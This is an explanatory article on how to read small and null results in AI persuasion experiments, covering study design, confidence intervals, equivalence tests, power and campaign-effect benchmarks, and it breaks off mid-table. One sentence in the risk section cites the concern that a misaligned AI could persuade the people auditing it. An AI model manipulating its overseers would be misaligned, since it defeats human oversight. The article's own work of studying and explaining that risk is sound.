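# What small and null results in AI persuasion experiments can and cannot show

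## What do AI persuasion experiments measure, and which of their results are called small or null?

In AI persuasion experiments, people read a message from a large language model, or chat with one, and then report their views on an issue. A large language model, such as ChatGPT or Claude, is a program that learns to produce text from very large amounts of existing text. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (Noels, Rogiers and colleagues, 2024), a survey since extended to October 2025, lists politics, public health, marketing, misinformation and charity as the main subjects.

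"Persuasion" has a broad meaning here. Jones and Bergen (2024), in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, define it as influencing someone through their thinking or decision-making, in a way the person could in principle resist. This includes both honest argument and manipulation. Most of the experiments also include both, and they count a ten-point shift the same whether a good reason or an invented statistic caused it.

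Several of the most quoted results sound reassuring. Giving a model personal data about the reader did not measurably increase its persuasiveness, much larger models persuaded little better than smaller ones, and models did no better than ordinary people. Researchers call a result null when they cannot statistically distinguish the estimate from zero, however uncertain that estimate is. A small result, which is easily confused with a null one, is an effect that researchers can distinguish from zero but that someone judges modest.

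### A typical experiment

Bai, Voelkel and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues*, ran three experiments of the usual form in late 2022, using OpenAI's early models GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. For the first, they recruited about 1,200 Americans through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Participants first answered five questions about a total smoking ban in public places, each on a scale from 0 to 100, and the researchers averaged the answers into one score. They dropped people who failed an attention check and people who already scored above 95, who had almost no room to move up.

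Software then randomly assigned each remaining participant to one of four groups. One group read an argument for the ban by GPT-3, which the researchers had asked to write a persuasive message of about 200 words. Another read an argument by a fellow Prolific user, who had written it in the hope of winning a $100 bonus for the most persuasive entry. A third read a GPT-3 message that a person had chosen from five. The control group read about an unrelated topic, such as the history of skiing. The researchers used 50 texts by GPT-3 and 50 by human writers, so the results did not depend on a single unusually persuasive message. After reading, everyone answered the smoking-ban questions again.

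Later experiments often replace the message with a chat. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), British adults chatted for two to ten turns with a model instructed to persuade them of a given political position. Participants could leave after two turns and still be paid, but the persuasive chats lasted seven turns and nine minutes on average.

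Some designs skip the opening question about the issue. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, collected demographic and political details first and asked about the issue only after the message. So did Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion*. (Kobi Hackenburg of the University of Oxford is first author of all three of these studies and a fourth below, so the dates help tell them apart.) The opening question makes the estimate more precise, because researchers can account for where each person started, but the estimate can be read as causal without it.

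The causal reading depends on random assignment. People differ in age, party, stubbornness and mood, and any of these could explain why someone ends up in favour of a smoking ban. Random assignment is unrelated to these differences, including the ones nobody thought to measure, so the groups start out alike on average. If their averages differ afterwards, only the treatment or chance can explain it. If people had instead chosen whether to chat with a persuasive bot, there would be many other possible explanations.

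Randomization makes the groups in an experiment comparable, but dropout can make them differ again. If a dull message drives impatient readers away, those who finish no longer resemble the control group. In their 2024 model-size experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues lost 188 participants after the attention check, about 0.5%. The dropout rate was highest among people assigned to the smallest model, whose messages were often incoherent, but only eight of them left.

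### What the control group does

The skiing article is an active control, meaning that the control group does the same kind of task as the treatment group, in this case reading, but nobody tries to persuade it on the issue. In a chat experiment, the equivalent is a chat about something else. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had control participants talk to ChatGPT-4o about a neutral, non-political topic. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), which extends the method from opinions to real petitions, also used a neutral conversation as the control.

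In *DeliberationBench* (2026), control participants chatted with the model about travel. Six of the study's twelve policy topics concerned interactions between people and chatbots, so simply using a chatbot could have changed someone's answers. Comparing policy chats with travel chats removes that effect from the estimate.

In the two 2024 Hackenburg studies, the control group read nothing. For a short text about foreign aid, having the control group read nothing rather than a text about skiing probably makes little difference to the result, though it changes what the experiment measures. Neither kind of control removes demand effects, where participants guess the answer the researchers want and give it. Bai and colleagues raise this possibility for their own results, but cite research suggesting that such effects do not usually occur in online survey experiments.

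### From group averages to percentage points

The persuasive effect is the difference in average agreement, after treatment, between people who received the persuasive message or chat and the control group. It is measured in percentage points (pp), each equal to one point on the 0 to 100 agreement scale. The figures in this table are invented.

| Group | Average before | Average after | Effect against control |
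|---|---|---|---|
| Control (unrelated text) | 50 | 51 | – |
| Generic AI message | 50 | 57 | 6 pp |
| AI message tailored to the reader | 50 | 58 | 7 pp |
| Message by a person | 50 | 57 | 6 pp |

The average among readers of the generic message rose by seven points, but the message's effect is six points, because the control group's average rose by one point without any persuasion. In real data, the groups' starting averages also differ slightly by chance, and researchers adjust for that with regression.

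An average effect of six percentage points could mean that every reader moved by six points, or that one in ten moved by sixty and the rest did not move, and the political consequences might be quite different. The average therefore does not show that six per cent of people changed their minds.

A relative increase is also different from a gain in percentage points. Hackenburg and Margetts wrote that a single GPT-4 message raised opposition to stronger digital privacy rights by nearly 50 per cent. The gain was between 6 and 8 points on the agreement scale, depending on the type of message. The relative figure is large because opposition was low to begin with.

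The size of an effect also depends on who is in the sample. In the 2025 chat experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues report an average effect of 9.4 percentage points across their conditions, and 15.2 points among participants who initially disagreed with the stance. Each figure therefore applies to a particular combination of model, issue, question and audience, and should not be read as a fixed strength of the model.

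Many AI persuasion studies ask participants how convincing they found a text, or which of two texts they prefer, instead of measuring whether their opinions changed. Noels and colleagues class such ratings as proxies, since a reader can admire an argument without changing their mind. The distinction matters especially in disputes over whether tailoring messages with personal data makes them more persuasive, because studies with conflicting results have sometimes measured different things.

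### Effects and advantages

The invented table contains two kinds of comparison. The six points for the generic message are an absolute effect, which compares AI persuasion with no persuasion. The one-point gap between the tailored and generic messages is a persuasive advantage, which is the difference between two persuasive effects. The gap of zero between the generic AI message and the human one is also a persuasive advantage.

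The control group's score cancels out when calculating the tailored message's advantage, which is (58 − 51) − (57 − 51) = 58 − 57. A researcher interested only in tailoring could therefore omit the control group. Without one, though, a gap near zero could mean either that both messages worked or that both failed.

In their microtargeting experiment, Hackenburg and Margetts found that both tailored and generic messages clearly moved opinion on three of four issues. On the fourth, renewable energy, neither did, perhaps because support was already very high. The lack of an advantage for tailored messages there is weak evidence about tailoring, since there was hardly any persuasion for it to improve.

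Most of the well-known null results concern whether one kind of message is more persuasive than another, and the same studies usually found that the messages had clear effects relative to a control. In Bai and colleagues' smoking-ban experiment, GPT-3's messages raised support by 3.6 points relative to the control, and human-written messages raised it by 3.4. The estimated difference between the two was 0.3 points, far too small to distinguish from zero. "AI is no more persuasive than people" and "AI messages change people's views" are both fair summaries of that experiment, but someone who hears only the first may well conclude that the AI messages had no effect.

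### Three claims

The claim that personal data add nothing rests mainly on Hackenburg and Margetts. They gave GPT-4 up to nine facts about each participant, such as age, religion and party, and had it write a message for that person in real time. On average, these microtargeted messages were not significantly more persuasive than GPT-4's generic ones. *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?* (2024) counted three trials that had compared the effects of targeted and untargeted messages on attitudes, and none showed a significant difference. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) found that neither customized nor interactive messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

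Accounts differ on how much such a null supports. In a University of Oxford (2024) news release, Margetts said the work had gone some way towards challenging the "grand claims" of big tech leaders about microtargeting. Four months later, in *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) agreed with two critics that their result was not conclusive. They wrote that they had not concluded that personalization is ineffective or that AI cannot improve it.

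The claim about model size is different because its main result is positive. In 2024 Hackenburg and colleagues had 24 models write 720 messages on ten American policy issues and tested them on nearly 26,000 people. A message from a model of average size moved readers by almost 6 points, and larger models were reliably more persuasive. But the returns diminished sharply, since each equal gain required multiplying the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) by the same factor. The null result comes from comparing particular models. Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo, then among the most capable available, did not significantly beat a model with 7 billion parameters. The trend across model sizes and the null between particular models are easy to quote as one finding, but they need different kinds of scrutiny.

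Parity means that AI and human persuaders have about the same effect. Noels and colleagues call it the most common outcome in the literature they surveyed. Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, combined 12 comparisons from seven studies, with 17,422 participants, and found no significant difference overall. The results varied a good deal across comparisons. The outcomes measured were policy support, intentions, ratings of a message, and whether people took a persuader's advice in a quiz. Since these do not share a scale, the pooled figure is in standardized units, not percentage points.

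Earlier findings that AI is about as persuasive as humans no longer hold for the best current models in text chat. In 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues compared frontier models with random members of the public, winners of a persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and championship debaters, and the models were more persuasive than every group. It still matters what the earlier results showed about earlier models, because other people based conclusions about risk on them.

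### Why the nulls matter for judging risk

Jones and Bergen divide the dangers of persuasive AI into misuse, where people use a model to cause harm, and misalignment, where the system causes harm without any user intending it. Propaganda and fraud are the usual examples of misuse. One misalignment risk, according to Hackenburg and colleagues, is that an AI system with the wrong objectives could persuade the people whose job is to audit it. They noted in 2024 that AI companies had included plans for measuring persuasiveness in their safety frameworks.

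Each of the three claims, if true, removes part of the worry about AI persuasion. If personal data add nothing, a campaign gains little by connecting its voter database to a chatbot. If model size adds little, the next, larger model should not be much more dangerous than the last, and the owners of the largest models have no great advantage. If AI is about as persuasive as people, it would replace persuaders the world already has. Jones and Bergen allow that the added impact of language models could be negligible for this reason, or because messages from opposing sides cancel out.

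Even if all three claims hold, they offer limited reassurance. A model that is only as persuasive as a human writer can still produce text faster and more cheaply, and Jones and Bergen treat speed and cost as a separate source of influence. The harm depends partly on the absolute size of the effect and the number of people reached, and a null result in a comparison with human writers establishes neither.

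These claims first need checking, because "no significant advantage" is a weaker claim than "no advantage worth worrying about". A result supports the stronger claim only if its confidence interval (the range of effect sizes that the data do not reject) excludes effects large enough to matter. Otherwise, the researchers may have failed to find an effect of that size.

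## What can a non-significant result rule out?

A non-significant result rules out only the effects outside its confidence interval. How much it rules out depends mostly on the size of the study. For example, in the invented trial from the previous section, the generic AI message had an effect of 6 points and tailoring added 1 more. Suppose each group had 1,000 people, and individual answers had a standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance between one person's answer and the group average) of 25 points.

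### Standard error, interval and p-value

If the researchers repeated the trial with new participants, the gap between the two messages would probably not be exactly 1 point again. The standard error (SE) measures how much it would typically vary from one repeat to the next. For two groups with n₁ and n₂ people and the same standard deviation (SD):

SE = SD × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂) = 25 × √(1/1,000 + 1/1,000) ≈ 1.12 points

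Quadrupling the number of participants would halve the standard error. Asking participants about the issue beforehand and adjusting for their answers also reduces it. If answers before and after correlate at 0.8, the adjustment multiplies the standard error by √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6, which is almost as large a reduction as tripling the sample would give. The example omits this adjustment to keep the arithmetic simple.

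In a trial this large, about 95% of repeats would give an estimate within 1.96 standard errors of the truth. That gives the 95% confidence interval:

estimate ± 1.96 × SE = 1 ± 2.2, or −1.2 to 3.2 points

The review *Impact of Sample Size and Its Estimation in Medical Research* gives the usual meaning of a 95% confidence interval: if researchers repeated the study many times, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true effect. Hoenig and Heisey (2001), in *The Abuse of Power*, also describe the interval as the range of values that the data do not reject. That reading, used earlier, is more useful here.

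The p-value is calculated by assuming a particular true advantage, usually zero. If the true advantage were zero, the p-value would be the probability of an estimate at least this far from zero in either direction. Here, the estimate divided by its standard error is z = 1/1.12 = 0.89, which gives p = .37. Researchers conventionally call a result significant when p is below .05, which happens when the 95% interval excludes zero.

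### Why p above .05 does not establish zero

Testing whether the true advantage was 2 points, instead of zero, would also give p = .37, because the estimate of 1 is equally far from both. The data are as compatible with a 2-point advantage as with none, so they don't justify a headline saying that tailoring adds nothing.

*Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence* (Altman and Bland, 1995) describes a medical trial that compared two treatments for bleeding veins in 100 patients, although the trial's own calculation had called for 1,800. The researchers concluded from a non-significant result that the treatments were equally effective, even though the 95% confidence interval included differences in cure rate of up to 20 percentage points.

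Altman and Bland's other example is a set of 24 trials of clot-dissolving drugs after heart attacks. Only five were individually significant, but together they showed a 22% reduction in deaths. Someone counting significant results would have concluded, by 19 trials to 5, that the treatment didn't work, and doctors were slow to appreciate its value.

Psychologists often make the same mistake of treating a non-significant result as evidence of no effect. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, found the words "no effect" in 108 articles in one social psychology journal, and in almost all of them the conclusion was based on a non-significant test.

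### Testing whether an effect is too small to matter

A significance test on finite data cannot show that an effect is exactly zero, but it can show that the effect is smaller than some chosen size. The method for doing this comes from drug regulation, where a manufacturer has to show that a generic drug reaches the bloodstream about as well as the original. Schuirmann, working at the US Food and Drug Administration, set out the now-standard version in *A Comparison of the Two One-Sided Tests Procedure and the Power Approach* (1987).

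An ordinary test assumes that there is no difference until the data show otherwise. An equivalence test assumes that there is a difference of at least some margin M, and the data have to overturn that. It consists of two one-sided tests, one against an effect of −M or lower and one against an effect of M or higher. In a large sample, both succeed at the 5% level when

(estimate + M) / SE > 1.645 and (M − estimate) / SE > 1.645

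With a margin of 3 points in the invented trial, the first ratio is (1 + 3)/1.12 = 3.6 and the second is (3 − 1)/1.12 = 1.8, so both tests succeed. The trial has shown that the true advantage of tailoring is smaller than 3 points in either direction. With a margin of 2 points, the second ratio falls to 0.9, so that test fails, and the trial has not shown whether the advantage is smaller or larger than 2 points.

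Readers can get the same answer from a 90% confidence interval, the estimate ± 1.645 × SE, which here runs from −0.8 to 2.8. If the whole interval lies between −M and M, the effect passes the equivalence test. A 5% test uses a 90% interval because each of the two tests allows a 5% error at its own end, which leaves 90% in the middle. The overall risk of wrongly declaring equivalence is still at most 5%, because the true effect cannot be both above M and below −M.

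Most papers print the 95% interval, which here reaches 3.2 and so extends beyond the 3-point margin. Using it is a stricter test than using the 90% interval, because it allows a 2.5% error rate at each end instead of 5%. Either interval is defensible, but readers should know which one a paper uses, particularly when the margin falls between the limits of the two.

If only harm matters, the lower test is unnecessary. Someone worried that tailored propaganda works too well has no reason to rule out that it works badly. They need only the one-sided 95% upper confidence bound:

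upper bound = estimate + 1.645 × SE = 2.8 points

Lakens calls this a test for inferiority and illustrates it with a replication of a study in which exposure to organic food had made people's moral judgements harsher. With 184 people, the replication could reject effects larger than 0.384 points on a seven-point scale. Because the original claim was only that judgements became harsher, the test against the upper bound would have been enough.

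Hoenig and Heisey note that in areas such as product safety and environmental damage, many people want this reversed burden of proof. These people want protection against missing a serious harm, whereas an ordinary significance test mainly protects against false alarms. AI persuasion is a similar case whenever someone cites a null result as a reason not to worry.

The margin has to come from outside the statistics. Schuirmann wrote that it should be set by experts in medicine and pharmacology, "not by the statistician!" It should also be fixed before anyone sees the data. Generic drugs have long had a standard margin. The 90% confidence interval for the ratio between the two drugs must lie between 0.80 and 1.25 (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026, *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*). Persuasion research has no such convention.

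Some researchers want to argue that an effect is exactly zero. For this, *Saying 'no' with confidence* (Halsey, 2025) recommends likelihood ratios and Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. Whether an effect is exactly zero hardly matters for judging risk, because a true advantage of 0.01 points would be as harmless as no advantage.

### How many people it takes

Power is the probability that a study will give a significant result if the true effect has a given size. The invented trial has excellent power to detect a 6-point effect but poor power to detect a 1-point effect, so calling a study "well-powered" means little without specifying the effect size.

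The minimum detectable effect is the true effect that a study would detect with a stated power, usually 80%. To be significant, an estimate has to be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. Estimates scatter around the true effect, and 80% of them fall above the point 0.84 standard errors below it. That point has to coincide with the threshold:

true effect − 0.84 × SE = 1.96 × SE, so true effect = 2.8 × SE

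In the invented trial this is 2.8 × 1.12 = 3.1 points. Putting the formula for the standard error into this one and solving for n gives the number of people needed in each of two equal groups:

n = 2 × (2.8 × SD / effect)²

| True difference | What it might be | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 6 points | Generic message against control | 272 |
| 3 points | Large advantage for tailoring | 1,089 |
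| 2 points | Moderate advantage for tailoring | 2,450 |
| 1 point | Small advantage for tailoring | 9,800 |

The required sample size grows with the inverse square of the effect, so detecting an effect one-sixth as large takes thirty-six times as many people. This is the main reason so many persuasion experiments show that AI messages work but not which kind works better. A team can recruit 300 people per group, find a clear effect against the control, and still have almost no chance of detecting a 1-point advantage for tailoring.

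Ruling out a difference with an equivalence test takes slightly more people than detecting a difference of the same size. According to Lakens's sample-size table, a study needs 1,713 people per group for an 80% chance of excluding a standardized effect of 0.1 (a difference of a tenth of a standard deviation) if the true difference is zero. On the invented scale, that is 2.5 points. Detecting a true 2.5-point difference with the same probability takes about 1,570 people per group.

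Questions about who is susceptible require even larger samples. Suppose the team wants to know whether tailoring helps more with Democrats than with Republicans, and each party makes up half the sample. The advantage within each party has a larger standard error than the overall advantage because it comes from half as many people. The difference between the two advantages has a larger standard error still, exactly twice that of the overall advantage. If that difference is also half as large as the overall advantage, Gelman, Krefman and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Hypothesizing an effect size by considering individual variation* that the study needs 16 times as many people.

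Gelman and colleagues also explain that researchers tend to plan for effects that are too large because they picture the treatment working as intended and forget the people for whom it works less well or not at all. For a direct intervention, their rough correction is to divide the expected effect by four, assuming that half the people do not respond and the rest respond by half the hoped-for amount on average. A team that expects tailoring to add 4 points when it works would recruit about 610 people per group. If the average effect is really 1 point, the team would need about 9,800 per group.

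### Power calculations after the result

When a result is not significant, researchers sometimes calculate the study's power afterwards, using the effect they observed. In the invented trial, power to detect a true advantage of 1 point is about 15%. Hoenig and Heisey show that this observed power is determined entirely by the p-value, so it adds no new information. A result exactly on the .05 threshold has an observed power of about 50%, and with an ordinary test of this kind, less significant results always have less. A non-significant result therefore never has high observed power, so researchers cannot cite high observed power as evidence that the true effect is zero.

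A non-significant result can be compatible with effects larger than the study's minimum detectable effect, so the minimum detectable effect is not an upper limit. The mistake is to reason that the true effect must be smaller because the study would probably have detected an effect of that size and did not. Hoenig and Heisey give a counterexample with an estimate of 2 and a standard error of 1.0255. The result is just short of significance, and the 95% interval runs from −0.01 to 4.01. The study had 97% power to detect an effect of 4, so reasoning from power would rule that effect out, even though it is inside the interval and the data do not refute it.

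Schuirmann set out to replace a rule that made this mistake. Regulators had accepted two drugs as equivalent if the difference between them was not significant and the study had an estimated 80% power to detect a difference that mattered. If the smallest difference that matters is 20 units, two drugs with an observed difference of 10 would pass in a small study with a standard error of 6. In a study with a standard error of 2, the same difference would be significant and the drugs would fail, even though the greater precision should make equivalence easier to establish.

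The opposite mistake is to dismiss a study because its power was low. The invented trial had only 43% power to detect a 2-point advantage for tailoring. Suppose it had found that tailored messages did 1 point worse than generic ones. The 95% interval would then run from −3.2 to 1.2, which excludes a 2-point advantage. If the true advantage were 2 points, an estimate that low would occur only about four times in a thousand. Low power made the trial unlikely to give a clear answer, but in this case it would have given one. Readers who have the interval don't need the power calculation to interpret the result.

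Power calculations made after a study can still be useful. Replication Index's *The Use of “Post-Hoc Power” Calculations* (2026) objects to the double standard of trusting power calculations made before a study and distrusting those made afterwards. The timing is harmless, but putting a study's own estimate back into the formula adds nothing to the interpretation of that estimate. Researchers can sensibly ask at any time whether the design could have detected an effect of, for example, 2 points, if that figure comes from outside the study.

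### Recovering an interval that a paper does not report

Many papers give an estimate and a p-value but no interval. Altman and Bland (2011), in *How to obtain the confidence interval from a P value*, show how to work backwards in three steps:

1. Convert p to z with z = −0.862 + √(0.743 − 2.404 × ln p), where ln is the natural logarithm.
2. Divide the estimate by z to get the standard error, ignoring any minus sign.
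3. Take the estimate ± 1.96 × SE.

If a paper on the invented trial reported only "advantage 1.0 point, p = .37", the formula would give z = 0.91 and a standard error of 1.10. The interval would then be −1.2 to 3.2, which matches the earlier one after rounding. Altman and Bland use the example of a trial of zinc supplements, where 49% of treated patients recovered within two days, compared with 32% of the others (p = .032). For that 17-point difference, the formula gives an interval of 1.4 to 32.6 points.

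The method needs a two-sided p-value. It is unreliable in small samples, though Altman and Bland suggest that it is roughly right from about 60 patients. Ratios such as relative risks have to be converted to logarithms first. If a paper has corrected its p-values for multiple comparisons, the recovered interval will be too wide.

Inexact p-values cause more trouble. If a paper reports only "p < .001", calculating the interval from .001 makes it too wide, which is at least cautious. But using .05 when the paper reports "p > .05" makes the interval too narrow. For the invented trial, it would run from 0 to 2 points and seem to exclude advantages above 2 points that the real interval allows.

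Calculating a standard error from an estimate and its p-value is less reliable for null results because it involves dividing one small number by another. For an estimate of 0.1 points with p = .93, the standard error seems to be about 1.1. But 0.1 could be rounded from anything between 0.05 and 0.15, so the standard error could be anywhere from about 0.6 to 1.7. The shortcut formula for z is also about 9% off at that p-value, though a spreadsheet's inverse normal function avoids this. The closer an estimate is to zero, the less reliable the recovered interval is, so it is better to calculate the standard error from group sizes and standard deviations if the paper gives them.

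### One significant result and one non-significant one

Suppose the invented trial had only 100 people per group and the same averages. The standard error of each comparison rises to 3.5 points. The tailored message's 7-point lead over the control is significant (p = .048), while the generic message's 6-point lead is not (p = .09). The two messages differ by only 1 point (p = .78). Yet a careless abstract could truthfully report that only the tailored message changed opinions significantly, and most readers would conclude that tailoring works.

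The statistician Andrew Gelman described this error in a 2005 blog post, *The difference between “statistically significant” and “not statistically significant”*, and later wrote a paper about it with Hal Stern. In his example, one experiment finds an effect of 25 with a standard error of 10, and another finds an effect of 10 with the same standard error. Only the first is statistically significant, but the difference between them is 15, with a standard error of √(10² + 10²) = 14.1, so it could easily be chance.

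A significant result and a non-significant one may not differ much from each other, even when their p-values are far apart. In *It's not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* (2019), Gelman compares a p-value of .2, which most people ignore, with one of .005, which most people consider very strong. If they come from two identical experiments, the results differ by only 1.1 standard errors. Two teams could run the same persuasion study and publish opposite headlines without their results really disagreeing. Researchers can avoid this mistake by estimating the difference directly and giving it its own confidence interval.

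### Why significant results from small studies exaggerate

With 100 people per group, the measured advantage for tailoring has to reach 6.9 points to be significant. If the true advantage is 1 point, every significant result will either be at least 6.9 times too large or have the wrong sign. This happens even when researchers do nothing wrong, because a result can only reach significance if chance moves it far from the true value.

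In *Beyond Power Calculations*, Gelman and Carlin (2014) call the average overstatement among significant results the exaggeration ratio. The power figures and the last exaggeration ratio in this table are theirs. The other ratios come from applying their method.

| True effect, in standard errors | Power | Average exaggeration if significant |
|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 10% | 3.7 times |
| 1 | 17% | 2.5 times |
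| 2 | 50% | 1.4 times |
| 2.8 | 80% | 1.1 times |

Gelman and Carlin's main example is a study of 2,972 Americans that reported that very attractive parents were more likely to have daughters, by 8 percentage points, with p = .015. From those two figures, Gelman and Carlin calculated a standard error of 3.3 points. Earlier research on births suggested that any true difference was well below 1 point, and the sample was far too small for an effect of that size. Even if the true difference were a full point, a significant result would overstate it about eightfold on average and would point in the wrong direction 19% of the time.

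*Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors*, a reply to Gelman and Carlin, accepts the warning but considers these statistics less useful than their popularity suggests. It favors testing directly against a minimum effect and reporting the critical effect size, which is the smallest estimate that could have been significant. The critical effect size is easier to use because it requires no guess about the true effect. For the small version of the invented trial it is 6.9 points, so a published 7-point advantage from a trial like that would have barely reached significance.

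Small samples are a reason to doubt alarming results about AI persuasion as well as reassuring ones. If journals and newspapers prefer significant findings, the small studies they publish or cover will overstate how much tailoring helps. Larger studies will then find smaller effects, and the effect may seem to have faded or failed to replicate when it was never that large.

### When the effect varies

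The intervals so far describe an average in one trial. A true effect can also differ between issues, models or audiences, and researchers call this real variation heterogeneity. *Meta analysis with a single trial* gives the standard model in two lines:

true effect in study j = overall average + study j's own deviation

estimate in study j = true effect in study j + sampling error

The deviations have a standard deviation of τ (tau), and their variance, τ², measures the heterogeneity. Recruiting more people shrinks the sampling error but leaves τ as it is. A prediction interval covers the true effect expected in a new study or on a new issue, and is approximately:

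average ± 1.96 × √(τ² + SE²)

Suppose tailoring has an estimated average advantage of 1 point across many issues, with a standard error of 0.5 points, and the advantage varies between issues with a standard deviation (τ) of 2 points. The 95% confidence interval for the average is 0 to 2 points, and the 95% prediction interval for a new issue is −3 to 5. The confidence interval excludes an average advantage of 3 points, but the advantage would still exceed 3 points on about one issue in six. Since a campaign can choose its issue, the prediction interval may matter more. With few studies, τ is also uncertain, so the prediction interval should be wider.

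### Four verdicts

Lakens distinguishes four outcomes, depending on whether an effect differs from zero and whether it passes an equivalence test. Among effects that differ from zero, his scheme doesn't separate those that are clearly important from those whose intervals include both trivial and important sizes. *Three-Sided Testing to Establish Practical Significance* describes a method that does, by also testing whether the effect is larger than the smallest effect of interest, M. Combining the two schemes gives four verdicts for a claim about harm.

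| Verdict | Rule | Example with M = 3 points | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaningful effect excluded | Upper bound below M, no clear difference from zero | Tailored against generic, 1,000 per group | −0.8 to 2.8 |
| Meaningful effect shown | Lower bound above M | Generic against control, 1,000 per group | 4.2 to 7.8 |
| Effect present but too small to matter | Clearly above zero, upper bound below M | Tailored against generic, 10,000 per group | 0.4 to 1.6 |
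| Inconclusive | M lies inside the interval | Tailored against generic, 100 per group | −4.8 to 6.8 |

"Clearly" means that the 95% interval excludes zero. The bounds are the ends of the 90% interval, and each is a one-sided 95% bound. If a paper reports only a 95% interval and that interval lies below M, the 90% interval does too.

A significant result can still be inconclusive about whether an effect is large enough to matter. For example, an interval from 0.5 to 5 points excludes zero, but the advantage could be too small to matter.

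Three of the four examples have the same estimated advantage of 1 point but lead to three different conclusions because the trials differ in size. The conclusion also depends on the margin. If an advantage of 2 points is enough to matter, the result of the trial with 1,000 people per group becomes inconclusive because it no longer rules out a meaningful effect.

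## How large must a persuasive effect be to matter?

People who call a persuasive effect small are comparing it with something, though they often don't say what. The comparison sets the smallest effect of interest, the size below which an effect would not matter for the decision at hand. Researchers could compare AI persuasion with other kinds of persuasion, with the number of votes that decides an election, or with what a plain AI message already achieves. Depending on the comparison, the smallest effect of interest ranges from less than 1 point to more than 90.

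### Campaign ads

In *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context*, Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020) tested 49 ads from the 2016 US presidential election while the campaign was under way. In each of 29 weeks, the polling company YouGov recruited 1,000 or 2,000 Americans, about 34,000 in all. The researchers randomly assigned them to watch campaign ads or a placebo ad for car insurance, then asked how they rated the candidate and how they planned to vote. Some ads were tested in several weeks, so there were 59 experiments.

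The average ad moved ratings of the candidate by 0.049 points on a five-point scale, in the direction its makers wanted. The reported standard error is 0.020, so the 95% interval is 0.01 to 0.09. Because a five-point scale has four steps, the effect is about 1.2 points on a 0 to 100 scale, with an interval of 0.2 to 2.2. Vote choice moved by 0.7 percentage points with a standard error of 0.7, so its interval is −0.7 to 2.1. The vote result is null, but it doesn't rule out a 2-point effect, which would be large for one ad.

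Coppock and his co-authors mainly wanted to know whether the small average effect hid large effects in particular contexts, and they found little sign of this across parties, states, sponsors, or attack and promotional ads. They estimate that the true effect on vote choice varies between experiments with a standard deviation of 2 points, which they consider small. But combining that figure with the standard error gives a 95% prediction interval of about −3.5 to 4.9 points for a new ad's effect. An ad near the top of that range would be very valuable to a campaign in a tight race. The amount of variation is uncertain, though, and a test for whether effects varied at all gave p = .07.

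This benchmark is only as good as it is because the team published every test. If journals had printed only the significant ones, readers would have seen four results, three of them in the wrong direction. The largest positive estimate was 0.43 points, nearly nine times the average. (The article itself put it above 0.5, a slip that *Errata On Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020), Science Advances 6(36)* corrects along with seven others, none of which changes a conclusion.)

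The experiments measured the effect of one more ad in a campaign that aired hundreds of thousands. Coppock and colleagues point out that a whole campaign could matter a great deal if the effects of repeated ads add up. Likewise, a single AI message or chat may have only a small effect, but many could matter a great deal if their effects add up.

### Campaign contact

Field experiments avoid the artificial setting of a survey. Kalla and Broockman (2017), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, combined 40 existing experiments on real campaigns' mail, phone calls, canvassing and ads, and added nine of their own on door-to-door canvassing. The existing experiments gave these averages:

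| Setting | Average effect on the vote | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| General election, contact in the last two months | 0.13 pp | −0.29 to 0.55 |
| General election, earlier contact, measured at once | 2.13 pp | −0.20 to 4.45 |
| General election, earlier contact, measured later | −0.59 pp | −2.52 to 1.35 |
| Primary elections | 4.51 pp | −1.40 to 10.42 |
| Ballot measures | 3.23 pp | 1.44 to 5.03 |

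Kalla and Broockman's best guess is that campaign contact in the last two months of a general election persuades about one voter in 800, and at most about one in 175. They think party labels explain much of the pattern. So late in a general election, most voters have heard the arguments and know which party they prefer, whereas a ballot measure has no party label. Ballot measures are probably the closer comparison for AI persuasion experiments, which mostly ask about policies.

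The narrow interval in the first row depends heavily on one direct-mail test, which has an estimate of 0.01. Weighting each of the 29 estimates by the inverse of its squared standard error, calculated from the published intervals, reproduces the average of 0.13 and its interval. This weighting gives the direct-mail test about 72% of the total weight. Without that test, the average would be about 0.4 points and the interval about −0.4 to 1.2. "Close to zero" would still be a fair description, but the upper bound would more than double.

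Evidence on personal contact was especially weak. The eight existing studies from the last two months of a campaign averaged −2 points with a standard error of 1.7, which gives a 95% confidence interval of −5.3 to 1.3. Kalla and Broockman therefore ran their own canvassing studies, which averaged zero. One of the exceptions, described in their brief for campaigns, was a canvassing group that used early experiments to find out which voters it could persuade. In one state, targeting those voters gained 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations than targeting by polls and intuition.

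The 6-point effect of a typical AI message is far larger than 0.13 points, but people in survey experiments have to read the message and answer questions about it immediately. Much of the gap between AI messages and presidential ads may also come from asking about policies instead of famous candidates. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) tested real campaign ads about policies in the same survey as a chatbot and found the two about equally persuasive.

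### From agreement to votes

Someone worried about elections needs to know how many votes a shift in agreement would change. Any estimate depends on a chain of assumptions, whether or not they are stated. The table below applies such assumptions to a two-candidate race, starting with the 6-point rise in agreement from the invented generic message described earlier.

| Step | Middle case | High case | Basis |
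|---|---|---|---|
| Shift in agreement in a survey | 6 points | 6 points | Invented trial |
| Vote share gained per point of agreement | 0.5 pp | 0.5 pp | Assumption |
| Share of the effect that survives outside a survey | 14% | 60% | Median and highest expert guesses |
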